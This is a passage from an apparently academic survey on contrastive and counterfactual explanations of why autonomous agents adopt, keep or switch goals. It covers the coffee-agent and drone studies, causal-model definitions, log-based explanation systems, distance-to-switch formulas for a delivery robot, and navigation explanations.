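So far the goals have come from the agent's own rules, but a person may also assign a goal that the agent does not pursue. In *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues describe agents that reject, revise or drop goals others give them, and list several good reasons for doing so. The agent may know something the person does not, may already be working on a task for someone else, or may lack the battery power. The goal may also be dangerous, violate the limits of the task or conflict with the agent's ethical constraints. These impediments differ in what would remove them. Charging the battery would fix a lack of power, but an agent with a fixed rule against harming people would refuse a harmful goal no matter what its operator supplied.

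In one of the paper's scenarios, a drone abandons a delivery to airlift a car crash victim to hospital, and doesn't return to the delivery afterwards. The drone can explain the switch by its programmed aim of preventing loss of life and by how serious the injuries looked. It can explain why it didn't finish the delivery later by the fuel it used carrying the victim. The answer to "What would have made you deliver it?" therefore depends on whether the question is about the time of the crash or after the rescue. Without the crash, the drone would have delivered the package on time, and with more fuel it could still have delivered it late.

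The paper uses invented scenarios and describes no implemented method, but it raises two practical difficulties. First, an agent that rejects a goal needs to show, as far as possible, that it could not have achieved the goal without violating one of its conditions, but proving that no suitable plan exists is not feasible in general. Second, an agent may change goals many times over thousands of actions, and it must either store the alternatives it considered or work them out again when someone asks. Jasinski's log is a compromise that stores only changes in goals and beliefs, so the rest has to be rebuilt. This works because the robot's rules stay the same. An agent whose rules changed would have to log those changes too.

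## Choosing the alternative, and what people make of the answer

A cleaning robot needs different reasons to explain why it swept rather than mopped than to explain why it swept rather than rested, even though both questions concern the same decision. The alternative named in the question, called the foil, determines which of the agent's reasons belong in the answer. Winikoff turns this idea into a procedure for BDI agents and tests how people respond to the narrower answers.

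### Three kinds of reason

The procedure works on a goal-plan tree, which shows how an agent can break a goal down into subgoals and finally into actions. Some goals require the agent to complete all their children. Others, called OR nodes, require it to pick one child, and a child may have a condition that must hold before the agent can pick it. The running example comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?* (2022), and concerns an agent with three ways of getting coffee:

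- The kitchen has poor but free coffee. The machine needs a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's.
- A colleague called Ann has a machine that makes decent free coffee, but she has to be in her office.
- A shop sells good coffee, but it is expensive and the agent needs money.

The reasons in an answer are desires, beliefs or valuings, a classification the coffee paper takes from Bertram Malle's work on how people explain their own behaviour. Desires and beliefs are also part of the BDI model. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, which Winikoff records as a preference for one option over another.

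People seem to like answers that contain valuings. In one survey for the coffee paper, 109 participants ranked five explanations of the agent's behaviour. They favoured one that combined valuings with beliefs and one that compared the options concretely, as in "better than the kitchen and cheaper than the shop". They ranked explanations that gave only beliefs, or a goal and beliefs, lower. In a second survey, about a software assistant, containing a valuing was the feature that correlated most strongly with a high ranking.

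To answer "Why did you do X?" without a foil, the method collects every goal above X in the tree except OR nodes. It leaves those out because "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee". It then adds the conditions that made X possible, the conditions that failed for options the agent could not take, and the agent's preference for X over each option it could have taken but did not.

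Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, walks to the kitchen and makes coffee. It has money, a colleague's card is available, and Ann is out. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" then consists of six reasons.

### What the foil removes

If the questioner adds "instead of a colleague's card", four of the six reasons become irrelevant. Winikoff finds them by locating the closest common ancestor of the fact X and the foil F, which is the lowest goal in the tree that lies above both. In the notation of the Winikoff paper, where ancest(C, X) means that C lies above X:

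ca(C, X, F) = ancest(C, X) ∧ ancest(C, F) ∧ ¬∃N [ancest(N, X) ∧ ancest(N, F) ∧ ancest(C, N)]

The last part excludes any C that has another common ancestor N below it. At the closest common ancestor, the agent made the choice that separated X from F. Its decisions higher up apply equally to both, so the filter removes them. The filter also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about X found nothing odd before X.

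The closest common ancestor of the two cards is the subgoal of getting a staff card. The table shows what remains and adds a second foil, going to the shop, which Winikoff's definitions also cover.

| Reason for getting its own card | Kind | Kept if the foil is a colleague's card? | Kept if the foil is going to the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No | Yes |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes | Yes |
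| A staff card was available | Belief | No | Yes |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No | Yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No | Yes |

The shop and the kitchen branch apart at the top of the tree, so this foil removes nothing from the answer. The answer includes Ann, who has no bearing on the choice between kitchen and shop, because the filter keeps the failed conditions of every option at the point of choice. A foil therefore shortens an answer only to the extent that it resembles what the agent did.

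A foil must also be something the agent could have done in place of X. Checking this fully would require searching through possible courses of action, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The closest common ancestor of X and the foil F must be an OR node, and each must be a possible first action under its own branch. Going to the shop passes, but paying at the shop does not, since the agent would have had to walk there first. The test does not check whether the foil's conditions held, which is sensible because a failed condition may be what the questioner needs to know about.

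When the questioner names no foil, the method computes an answer for every valid foil and takes their union:

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), over all valid foils f of X

When the foil is unstated, the explanation combines the reasons relevant to each valid foil, so it drops a reason only if that reason is irrelevant to all of them. The coffee agent's valid foils are the colleague's card, the shop and Ann's office. All six reasons are relevant to the shop, so the explanation drops none of them.

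### From actions to goals

Winikoff's method explains actions, not the selection of goals. Part of it also applies to selecting goals, because many nodes in the tree are themselves goals. For example, getting kitchen coffee and getting shop coffee are both subgoals, and the reasons for choosing between them are the conditions and preferences at the node above. The tree cannot explain why the agent wanted coffee, because that goal has no node above it.

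The cleaning robot's sweeping and mopping goals have the same problem. They come from separate rules and have no common ancestor, so neither can be a foil for the other. A developer could join them under an artificial OR node and turn the robot's blocking beliefs into conditions. The answer to "Why sweep rather than mop?" would then include that the mopping condition failed. This condition requires enough battery, enough room for dirt and a working mop. But the method negates the condition as a whole, so the owner would learn only that at least one of the three was missing, not that all of them were.

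Even a correct contrastive answer doesn't show what would have reversed the decision. Of the six reasons for not going to the shop, only two would have sent the agent there if changed on their own: the availability of a staff card and the preference for the kitchen. If Ann had been in, the agent might have gone to her office, and without its own card it would have borrowed a colleague's. Winikoff leaves three other types of question to future work: what would happen if the situation changed in a certain way ("what if?"), what would have to change to produce a given behaviour ("how to be?"), and what changes would leave the behaviour as it is ("how to still be?"). The adoption question is "how to be?" applied to goals.

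### Leaving out what the asker knows

Tim Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* gives a more general definition, which applies to any agent whose decisions a structural causal model can represent. In such a model, some variables get their values from outside, and a function computes each of the others from the rest of the model. To find what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its function with a fixed value and recomputes whatever depends on it.

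Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. An answer is therefore a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X is a set of variables, x their actual values and y the values they would have had with the foil. The pair is a contrastive cause if it meets five conditions:

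1. X = x is at least part of a cause of the fact.
2. The foil is false in the actual situation.
3. In some hypothetical setting of the model's variables, X = y is at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. The two halves have no variable with the same value.
5. No larger set of variables meets the other conditions.

For the cleaning robot, the actual half of the pair is a battery of 35, a cargo of 85 and a broken mop, and the other half could be a battery of 40, a cargo of 79 and a working mop. Jasinski's formulas returned the three impediments as separate explanations, while Miller's definition keeps them together because the robot mops only if all three change. Miller also proves that setting the variables in a complete, consistent set of contrastive causes to their foil values makes the foil true and the fact false, as a counterfactual explanation must. However, the fifth condition requires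 every difference rather than the smallest change that would work.

If the foil is impossible in the model, condition 3 fails and there is no contrastive cause. Miller considers this reasonable, because the right reply is that the foil could not have happened.

An explanation must also be something the asker does not already know. Miller represents the asker's knowledge as the set of situations they consider possible. A fact can be part of the explanation only if it is true in some of these situations and false in others.

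In one of Miller's examples, a planner has the goals G₁ and G₃. Action A₁ achieves both, action A₂ achieves G₂ and G₃, and the planner chooses A₁. (This assumes that it doesn't add A₂ merely to achieve G₃ a second time, although the equations in the paper contain no such rule.) The contrastive cause of choosing A₁ rather than A₂ is that G₁ was a goal and G₂ was not, and both facts would have had to be reversed for the planner to choose A₂ instead. If the asker already knows about G₁, the explanation can be shortened to "G₂ was not a goal."

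That is a good answer to "why?", but acting on it would not produce the foil. If the asker also gave the planner G₂, it would still have G₁ and would carry out both actions. Similarly, if the cleaning robot's owner knows about the broken mop, they would hear only about the battery and the cargo, and might fix those two and expect the robot to mop. An answer to an adoption question should therefore include the facts that a "why" answer can leave out.

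Sometimes the asker knows the facts but not the rules. Miller describes someone who knows all the planner's goals and actions and asks why it chose a preparatory action, A₃, rather than A₂. If they also know that A₂ has a precondition, they can infer that it did not hold and need no explanation. If they don't, the explanation is the missing rule. For example, an owner who can see that the mop is broken may need to be told that the robot won't mop without a working one.

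Miller's definition works as well for explaining goals as for explaining actions, if the model contains functions that produce the goals. In the planning example, the goals come from outside the model, so the model can explain an action by citing a goal, but it cannot explain the goal itself.

### Finding the moment the foil became impossible

Two systems from 2026 look for contrastive reasons in the record of what an agent did. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, take a log from an agent written in AgentSpeak, together with an event and a named foil. Their method has four steps:

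1. Find the plan that produced the event.
2. Find the plans that could have produced the foil. If there are several, choose the one whose preconditions are most like those of the actual plan.
3. List the preconditions that the foil plan has and the actual plan lacks.
4. For each of these, find the last event in the log that made it fail before the agent chose its plan.

In their main example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The foil plan requires beer in the fridge, and the log shows that in cycle 8 the robot reached the fridge, found it empty and dropped its belief that there was beer inside. Strictly speaking, step 3 also returns the condition that the robot is not already holding a beer. That condition was true, so it did not block the plan, and the authors leave it out.

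Winikoff's filter would find the same missing belief, but Ex-Plan adds when and how it went missing. That history can matter when someone asks what would have reversed a decision. Davies and Esfandiari also describe a cleaning robot that skips the dining room and goes on to the kitchen. The foil plan, cleaning the dining room, fails two conditions because the room is no longer next in line and is crowded. According to the log, a report of heavy foot traffic led the robot to change which room came next. That report accounts for both failures, and the robot would probably have cleaned the dining room without it. Ex-Plan doesn't rerun the agent to check this.

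Ex-Plan needs the user to name the foil, the alternative plan to compare against, and it can only explain why a foil was blocked. If the agent could have followed either plan, Ex-Plan could explain its preference only if the log recorded the reason. The paper tests the method on three small programs, including one for a car that turns left to avoid traffic, but not on people.

*AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, addresses a gap in the goal-plan tree, which cannot distinguish repeated uses of the same plan. The system attaches a time to every desire, belief and valuing, and takes each from the plans the agent actually ran. A foil is optional and works as a filter, as in Winikoff's earlier method. The system also defines two message types, AskWhy and TellWhy, that let one agent request and receive another's reasons.

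The question in the case study is why a robot picked up garbage at time 2. The answer includes the beliefs that there was no garbage at time 1 and that there was some at time 2, which would contradict each other without the times. However, the question has no foil and the log was translated by hand, so the case shows that the time stamps work but doesn't test the contrastive part.

AgentSpeaX also leaves for future work any plans that start when the agent gains or loses a belief. This is a serious gap for questions about goals, because a robot that notices dirt and forms the goal of mopping it would naturally use such a plan. The system can report that the robot picked something up because it had the goal of cleaning, but it may not be able to trace that goal to the observation behind it.

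### How much shorter the answers are

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and up to five children per goal, sizes based on a published tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in a tree and every valid foil for it, Winikoff counted the reasons in both explanations.

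For full explanations of more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly flat, so the difference in length grew as full explanations got longer. This is presumably because longer explanations contain more goals and choices from above the point where the fact and foil diverge, and the filter removes these. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

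The test gives every valid foil equal weight, but people probably don't. Miller notes that facts and foils are often closely related, so someone is more likely to ask why a program classified a bird as a crow instead of a magpie than why it didn't choose an emu. Since close foils remove the most, the typical saving might be larger in practice than in the test. It would be smaller if people often left the foil unstated.

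### The experiment

Winikoff then recruited participants online and received 161 responses. Thirty people failed at least one of two attention checks, and another 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 responses for analysis. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive explanations, and a third saw none. Everyone read about two systems, a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. At the end, all participants saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and chose between them.

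| Scenario | What the system did | Reason in the contrastive answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| 2 | Mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| 3 | Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| 4 | Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Full |
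| 5 | Gave supplies to a responder | It was there with the supplies, not yet delivered | No significant preference |
| 6 | Flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No significant preference; opinions split |

People trusted the robot and the drone more after reading contrastive explanations than after reading full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.04). In scenarios 1 and 2, people who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had done the right thing.

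The two groups gave similar ratings for the quality of the explanations and their level of detail in all six scenarios. Contrastive explanations improved how well people felt they understood the system only in scenario 2 (p = 0.04). One such result in six tests is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce at least one about a quarter of the time if the tests were independent. The AgentSpeaX paper says the experiment showed that contrastive explanations support trust and understanding better than full ones, which is fair for trust but too strong for understanding.

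People who read no explanation had a median trust of 3.33 in the pancake robot and 3.5 in the drone, and neither type of explanation led to significantly different trust. (The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations in this comparison, but in either order both are below the medians for no explanation.) In scenarios 3 and 4, people who read a full explanation were significantly less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Contrastive explanations may therefore do better than full ones mostly because they avoid the harm that long answers do. But with about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of contrastive explanations over no explanation.

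Winikoff suspects that explanations reduce trust when they are too long or complex. The paper also cites Kaptein and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to follow a system's recommendations when given explanations, and speculated that this was because the explanations repeated what people already knew. If so, Miller's rule against telling askers what they know would have practical as well as theoretical benefits.

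In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone's job was to deliver supplies, but its full explanations included "I have a task to guide the first responder." The contrastive explanations left this out. A reader who noticed the mismatch could reasonably have trusted the drone less for that reason too, regardless of the answer's length.

### When the answer is to a different question

Preferences may have split because some answers used a foil that participants did not have in mind. Winikoff proposes this for scenario 3, where the software contrasted using the spatula with flipping the pancake by throwing it. Both ways of flipping require the first side to be ready, so the filter removed that reason and left "I have a spatula." Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake now instead of cooking it longer would have found that answer useless. People preferred the full explanation, which mentioned that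 the first side was ready.

The same reading fits scenario 4 even better, and of the six scenarios it is the closest to a question about switching goals. The drone had accepted a request to guide a responder, but its battery was low, so it flew towards a charging station. An observer would most likely wonder why it wasn't guiding the responder. The contrastive answer instead explained why it was flying to the station rather than charging its battery (it had not arrived yet). Only the full explanation mentioned the low battery, which was why the drone had put off guiding the responder. The preference for the full answer was strongest in this scenario.

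This is a guess, because Winikoff did not ask participants which alternative they had expected. It also doesn't explain why, in the same two scenarios, full answers lowered confidence compared with no answer. But it supports Winikoff's advice to have users state the foil, and it suggests that for questions about goals the foil should be another goal. A foil one step further along the same plan will tend to filter the reason for the switch out of the answer.

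### Trust and prediction

Higher trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. Winikoff describes both systems as trustworthy, and neither makes a mistake in any of the scenarios, so the experiment cannot show whether contrastive answers help people notice when an agent has chosen badly or just make them more comfortable with whatever it does. Participants rated their own understanding and did not have to predict what the system would do next.

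An explanation can increase people's trust in an agent without helping them predict what it will do. If the cleaning robot gives its low battery as the only reason for not mopping, its owner may trust it more for the clear answer, yet wrongly expect it to mop once it has charged.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), Amitai and colleagues used a task closer to prediction. Participants in two studies judged the preferences of agents that had learned their behaviour from rewards, and these judgements could be right or wrong. Some explanations showed the outcome of an action the agent did not take, some broke its expected reward into parts, and some did both. The first study kept 115 participants, each of whom saw one type of explanation, and the second kept 49. According to Winikoff, Amitai and colleagues also found that the explanations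 people prefer are not always the most effective. The two results are not quite comparable, because "effective" here meant that participants judged the agent's preferences correctly, while in the other result it meant that they trusted the agent.

According to Winikoff, a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues found that people who received contrastive explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour did not understand it significantly better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations. But they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This may be because holding someone accountable involves asking what they could have done instead, and a contrastive explanation addresses a specific alternative.

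Whether an answer is good therefore depends on what the person wants it for. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), by Gyevnar and colleagues, lists several reasons people want a self-driving car's behavior explained, including to learn what the car will do next, why it did not make some other decision, and what it would have done if something had been different. A contrastive answer directly serves the second reason, but someone who asks what would make an agent change its goal has the third. An experimenter could test whether an answer serves that person by describing a new situation, such as a charged battery and a mop that is still broken, and asking them which goal the robot would pursue.

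## Finding the smallest change when an agent scores its goals

An agent that gives each goal a numerical score can report how close its decision was, whereas a robot that only ranks its goals can report just that it put sweeping above mopping. The scoring agent computes its scores from features of its situation, such as how urgent a job is, and pursues the goal with the highest score. Each possible situation can be treated as a point, and the points where a given goal scores highest form a region. To answer a retention question, one looks for the point nearest to the agent's actual situation in any other region. For an adoption question, one looks only in the region of the goal that the question names.

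### The distance to a rival goal

Suppose that the score of goal *i* is linear, so that s_i(x) = w_i · x + c_i. Here x lists the features of the situation, w_i gives the weight of each feature for that goal, and c_i is a constant. The agent is pursuing goal *a*, which leads a rival *r* by the gap s_a(x) − s_r(x). If the situation changes by δ, the gap changes by (w_a − w_r) · δ. A change of a given length therefore closes the gap fastest when it points directly against w_a − w_r, and each unit of that change closes the gap by ‖w_a − w_r‖, the length of the difference in weights. The distance to the nearest tie is

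d(a, r) = [s_a(x) − s_r(x)] / ‖w_a − w_r‖

The decision is harder to reverse when the chosen goal has a bigger lead. It is easier to reverse when the two goals' weights differ more, because the same change in the situation then changes the gap between their scores more. If the weights are identical, no change in the situation can reverse the goals' order.

A retention question requires computing this distance for every rival and taking the smallest. The change with the smallest distance always produces a real switch, because if a third goal were already ahead of *a* at that point, the path there would have crossed a nearer tie between *a* and the third goal. *The Missing Margin* (2023) also takes the smallest distance for neural networks, but it runs a separate numerical search for each rival class because the formula does not apply to them.

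Adoption questions need more care, because a third goal may be ahead of both *a* and the named goal where those two tie. *Dynamics to decision* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of classifiers, points out that such a tie is not an active decision boundary. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, therefore require the target *t* to beat every other option *j* in the new situation x′:

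(w_j − w_t) · x′ + (c_j − c_t) < 0, for all j ≠ t

This formulation was written for classifiers that pick the class with the highest linear score, but it also applies to an agent that picks its goal the same way. Standard solvers can find the nearest x′ efficiently.

### A robot with three goals

Suppose a delivery robot looks at two features, the urgency *u* of its parcel and its battery level *b*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Currently, *u* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.4.

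| Goal | Score | Score now |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 2u + b | 1.8 |
| Return to base | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recharge | 2 − 2b | 1.2 |

Delivering scores 0.3 higher than returning to base. The weights for these two goals differ by (2, 1), a vector of length √5 ≈ 2.24, so the distance to a tie is 0.3 / 2.24 ≈ 0.134. Delivering scores 0.6 higher than recharging, and those weights differ by (2, 3), a vector of length √13 ≈ 3.61, so the distance is 0.6 / 3.61 ≈ 0.166. The nearest switch is therefore to returning to base, at *u* = 0.58 and *b* = 0.34. The robot could explain that it would have stopped delivering and gone back to base if the parcel had been slightly less urgent and its battery slightly lower.

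The nearest tie between delivering and recharging is at *u* = 0.608 and *b* = 0.262. Both goals score about 1.48 there, but returning still scores 1.5, so the robot would go to base. To win, recharging must also reach 1.5, which requires a battery of 0.25 or less. The nearest point that satisfies both conditions is *u* = 0.625 and *b* = 0.25, at a distance of 0.168. All three goals tie at exactly that point, so the robot would need a little less battery to choose recharging. (Strictly, this means there is no nearest situation in which recharging wins outright. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gets round the difficulty by counting a tie as a win for the target, and admits that this is debatable.)

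Here the two-goal formula is only slightly wrong, giving 0.166 instead of 0.168, but its error can be much larger. If returning scored 1.7, delivery would still score highest at present and its tie with recharging would stay where it is, so the formula would still give 0.166. However, the robot would not recharge until its battery had fallen to 0.15, a distance of 0.25.

Changing one feature at a time shows why the two kinds of question need separate answers. If only the urgency falls, the robot returns to base once *u* is below 0.55. It never recharges, because the score for recharging does not depend on urgency and stays at 1.2. If only the battery falls, the robot recharges once *b* is below 0.2 and never returns to base. "The parcel was urgent" is a good answer to "Why did you keep delivering?", but it would not help an owner who wanted the robot to recharge, because lowering the urgency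 would make it return to base instead.

An adoption distance can never be smaller than the retention distance, because an agent that switches to the named goal has also left its current one. When the two are equal, no other goal can be reached with a smaller change.

### What it costs to switch

If the robot compared only these scores, small fluctuations in urgency or battery could make it turn round repeatedly. A designer can prevent this by adding a penalty for leaving the current goal, so that a rival goal has to outscore it by more than the penalty. This increases every gap by the same amount, but it increases the distances by different amounts. The table shows the effect of a penalty of 0.3.

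| New goal | Nearest situation, no cost | Distance | Nearest situation, cost of 0.3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | u = 0.580, b = 0.340 | 0.134 | u = 0.460, b = 0.280 | 0.268 |
| Recharge | u = 0.625, b = 0.250 | 0.168 | u = 0.562, b = 0.192 | 0.250 |

Switching to recharging now takes the smallest change. Each unit of change closes the gap to recharging faster than the gap to returning, so overcoming the extra 0.3 takes less additional change for recharging. The order of the two goals reverses at a cost of about 0.19. Above that, "What would have made you stop delivering?" and "What would have made you recharge?" have the same answer.

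A switching cost also makes the robot's choice depend on which goal it was already pursuing. At *u* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, delivering scores 1.6 and returning scores 1.5. A robot that is already delivering will continue, and so will one that is already returning, because neither alternative scores more than 0.3 higher. If someone asks what would have made the returning robot deliver, one true answer is that it would have delivered if that had already been its goal. Cox's function β(*s*, *g*) allows for this answer because it takes the current goal as well as the current state, whereas a method that used only the state would miss it.

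### What counts as small

All these distances treat a change of 0.1 in urgency as equal to a change of 0.1 in battery, although nothing in the robot's scores justifies this. Using different units can change which goal the smallest change leads to, even though the robot behaves identically. If the designer had recorded urgency from 0 to 100 and left the battery as a fraction, the smallest change would barely alter urgency and would lower the battery to about 0.2, making the robot recharge. That is a distance of 0.2, whereas returning to base would require cutting urgency by at least 7.5 points. If the designer had instead recorded the battery from 0 to 100 and urgency as a fraction, the smallest change would make the robot return to base, at a distance of 0.15, while recharging would be 15 units away.

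Artelt and Hammer describe a popular remedy: divide the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays from its median in a set of data, and add up the results. Suppose the delivery robot's battery typically strays by 0.2 and the urgency of its parcels by 0.05. Letting the battery fall from 0.4 to 0.2, which makes the robot recharge, then counts as 1. The smallest change that makes it return to base is to lower urgency by 0.075 and battery by 0.15, which counts as 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. By this measure, recharging is the nearest alternative goal even without a switching cost.

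This remedy needs a record of past situations, and it changes what "smallest" means. A change now counts as small if it is ordinary compared with that record, though it may still be hard for the owner to bring about. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce answers that alter few features, which makes them easier to put into words. For instance, without the weights, the smallest change that leads to recharging lowers the battery by 0.2 and alters nothing else. A robot that reports a minimal change should therefore also report how it measured the change.

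### Beliefs that would have changed a robot's route

*Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) applies the idea to a robot whose scores are not linear. The robot has to reach a point it cannot yet see in a building it has only partly mapped, and it tries to travel as short a distance as possible. It chooses between subgoals, and pursuing a subgoal means exploring beyond one boundary between known and unknown space, such as the far end of a hallway. The destination never changes, so the explanations cover why the robot pursued one subgoal and what would have made it pursue another.

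For each subgoal, a neural network looks at a panoramic image and estimates three quantities. P_S is the probability that this way leads to the destination, R_S is the expected cost of going on if it does, and R_E is the expected cost of exploring it if it turns out to be a dead end. If D is the distance to the subgoal, the expected cost of trying it first is

Q = D + P_S · R_S + (1 − P_S) · (R_E + Q_next)

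where Q_next is the expected cost of the best remaining subgoal after this one has failed. The robot picks the subgoal with the lowest Q. Because of Q_next, the cost of each subgoal also depends on what the robot believes about the others, so there is no simple formula for the distance to a switch.

Stein finds the change by gradient descent, adjusting the neural network in many small steps. Each step goes in the direction that most quickly reduces the difference in expected cost between the subgoal someone asks about and the one the robot chose, and the procedure stops when the difference reaches zero. The resulting changes in the estimates are the explanation. In one maze, a green path on the floor marked the only way to the destination, but a badly trained robot ignored it. It explained that it would have followed the path if it had estimated that its own choice was 36% likely to succeed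 instead of 98%, and the green path 94% instead of 86%. The explanation also included two small changes in expected costs.

With three estimates per subgoal, a full list of changes would be too long to read. The program therefore ranks the estimates by how much they contribute to closing the gap and adjusts the network using only the most important ones, usually four. The others still change a little, because the same network produces them all. Adjusting the network until the four estimates have changed as stated does change the robot's choice, and Stein argues that this keeps the explanation accurate. However, changing only those four estimates and holding the rest fixed might not change the choice.

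Stopping at the first crossing keeps the change fairly small but doesn't guarantee that it is the smallest. The steps are small as measured by the network's internal parameters, not by the probabilities that the robot reports. The stopping test compares only two subgoals, so if there are three or more, a third could have the lowest cost when the difference between those two reaches zero, as returning to base did when delivering and recharging tied.

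To test whether the explanations contain useful information, Stein trained the robot with the same procedure that generates them. If they don't, the robot should perform badly. First, a simple planner that treats all unseen space as empty made 1,000 journeys in each of two simulated environments. At every step, an oracle with access to the whole map recorded which subgoal it would have chosen. Stein then took one explanatory step for each record, adjusting the network so that the oracle's subgoal looked better than the best-scoring alternative.

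| Planner | Average distance, mazes | Improvement | Average distance, university buildings | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple planner, no learning | 19.45 | – | 46.70 | – |
| Trained without explanatory steps | 19.17 | 1.3% | 44.34 | 5.1% |
| Trained with all estimates | 14.94 | 23.2% | 43.52 | 6.8% |
| Trained with the four most important | 14.94 | 23.2% | 42.46 | 9.1% |

The averages come from 1,000 new journeys per planner and environment. The result for the buildings is more informative, although the gain is smaller. In the mazes, ordinary training on labelled examples would have been enough to perform well, so Stein cut the weight of that training by a factor of 40 for all the learned planners to make the effect of the explanatory steps clearer. The 1.3% therefore understates what the robot could have learned without those steps.

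Stein also used single explanations as corrections. From the building journeys, Stein took the 50 in which the trained robot did worst compared with the simple planner, and intervened once in each, at the start of the longest stretch in which the robot disagreed with the oracle. The robot then kept the adjusted network for the rest of the journey. Corrections based on four estimates succeeded in 37 of the 50 journeys and cut the average distance from 124.24 to 93.77. Corrections based on all the estimates succeeded in 43 and cut it to 92.81. The simple planner averaged 85.05 on the same journeys, so both kinds of correction removed most of the robot's extra distance. Some corrections failed because the adjustment stalled before the robot's choice changed, or led to impossible values such as negative costs.

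These experiments show that the reported changes can improve the robot's behaviour. They involved no human participants, so they don't show that people can understand or use the answers. Stein also points out that a robot trained to travel efficiently may learn to overestimate some probabilities because that stops it from missing good routes. If it then said "I thought this way was 90% likely to succeed", it would correctly report the number behind its decision, but that number would overstate the chance of success.

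### What else could have been different

The delivery robot's answers changed its situation, and those of Stein's robot changed its beliefs about unseen space. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) list more things that an explanation could change. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, and so develops a policy that maps each state to an action. At the time, counterfactual explanations for such agents changed only features of the state and explained only single actions, which Gajcin and Dusparic argue is too narrow. Drawing on a model by Dazeley and colleagues, they name five things that can affect an agent's decision, and they say an explanation could reverse an action, a plan or a whole policy.

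Their scheme treats the goal as an input, so none of its 15 combinations is a question about keeping or adopting a goal. The five factors can still apply to such questions if the goal becomes the outcome, as in the last column of the table for the delivery robot.

| What varies | Example for an action or route | Example for the delivery robot's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the state | With different feature values, the agent would have chosen another action | With a battery below 0.2, it would have recharged |
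| Goal | A taxi would have taken the shorter route if it had not been going to pick up another passenger | With a switching cost, it might have kept returning if it had already been doing so |
| Preference between objectives | A car would have braked if it had valued safety above speed | With a weight of 1.5 on urgency instead of 2, it would have returned to base |
| Outside event | A car would have taken the shorter road if nothing had blocked it | If the customer had cancelled, it would have returned to base |
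| Expectations, such as laws and conventions | Under other social rules, the agent would have acted differently | If a by-law banned evening deliveries, it would have returned to base |

Different factors are useful to different people. A customer can cancel an order, but only the designer can change the weight on urgency. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that answers about objectives are particularly useful to developers, who are known to struggle to set such weights. In the delivery example, lowering the weight on urgency, like lowering urgency itself, can send the robot to base but can never make it recharge.

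Allowing all five factors makes "smallest" harder to define. Urgency and battery at least both describe the situation, but there is no obvious way to compare the size of a battery lower by 0.2, a weight lower by 0.5 and a new by-law. Gajcin and Dusparic accept that some changes may be harder to make than others and say that a measure of size should reflect this, but they don't propose such a measure. They also want it to include time, because two states can have similar features yet be many steps apart.

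### Goals that an observer has to infer

A learned policy may contain no list of goals, only a function from states to actions, so we have to decide what the agent's goal is before we can ask what would have changed it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts a set of states as the agent's intention if, from every state, the agent's policy reaches that set with the highest probability any policy could achieve. This test is strict, since a single action that lowers the probability is enough to fail it. It is also too easy to pass when every policy would reach the set anyway. By this standard, a ball rolling downhill intends to reach the bottom. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) addresses both problems by comparing the agent's policy with the worst possible policy as well as the best, and it considers counterfactual situations if the evidence is limited.

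*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) works only from observed behaviour. It records agents playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup, and describes each state by simple facts such as "holding soup". It uses the recordings to estimate how likely each action and next state is in each state. A person then guesses at a desire, such as delivering soup, and specifies the states and the action that would fulfil it. The agent's intention in a given state is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire, summed over all the paths by which it could do so. In one state of the simplest kitchen, the intention to deliver soup was 0.82.

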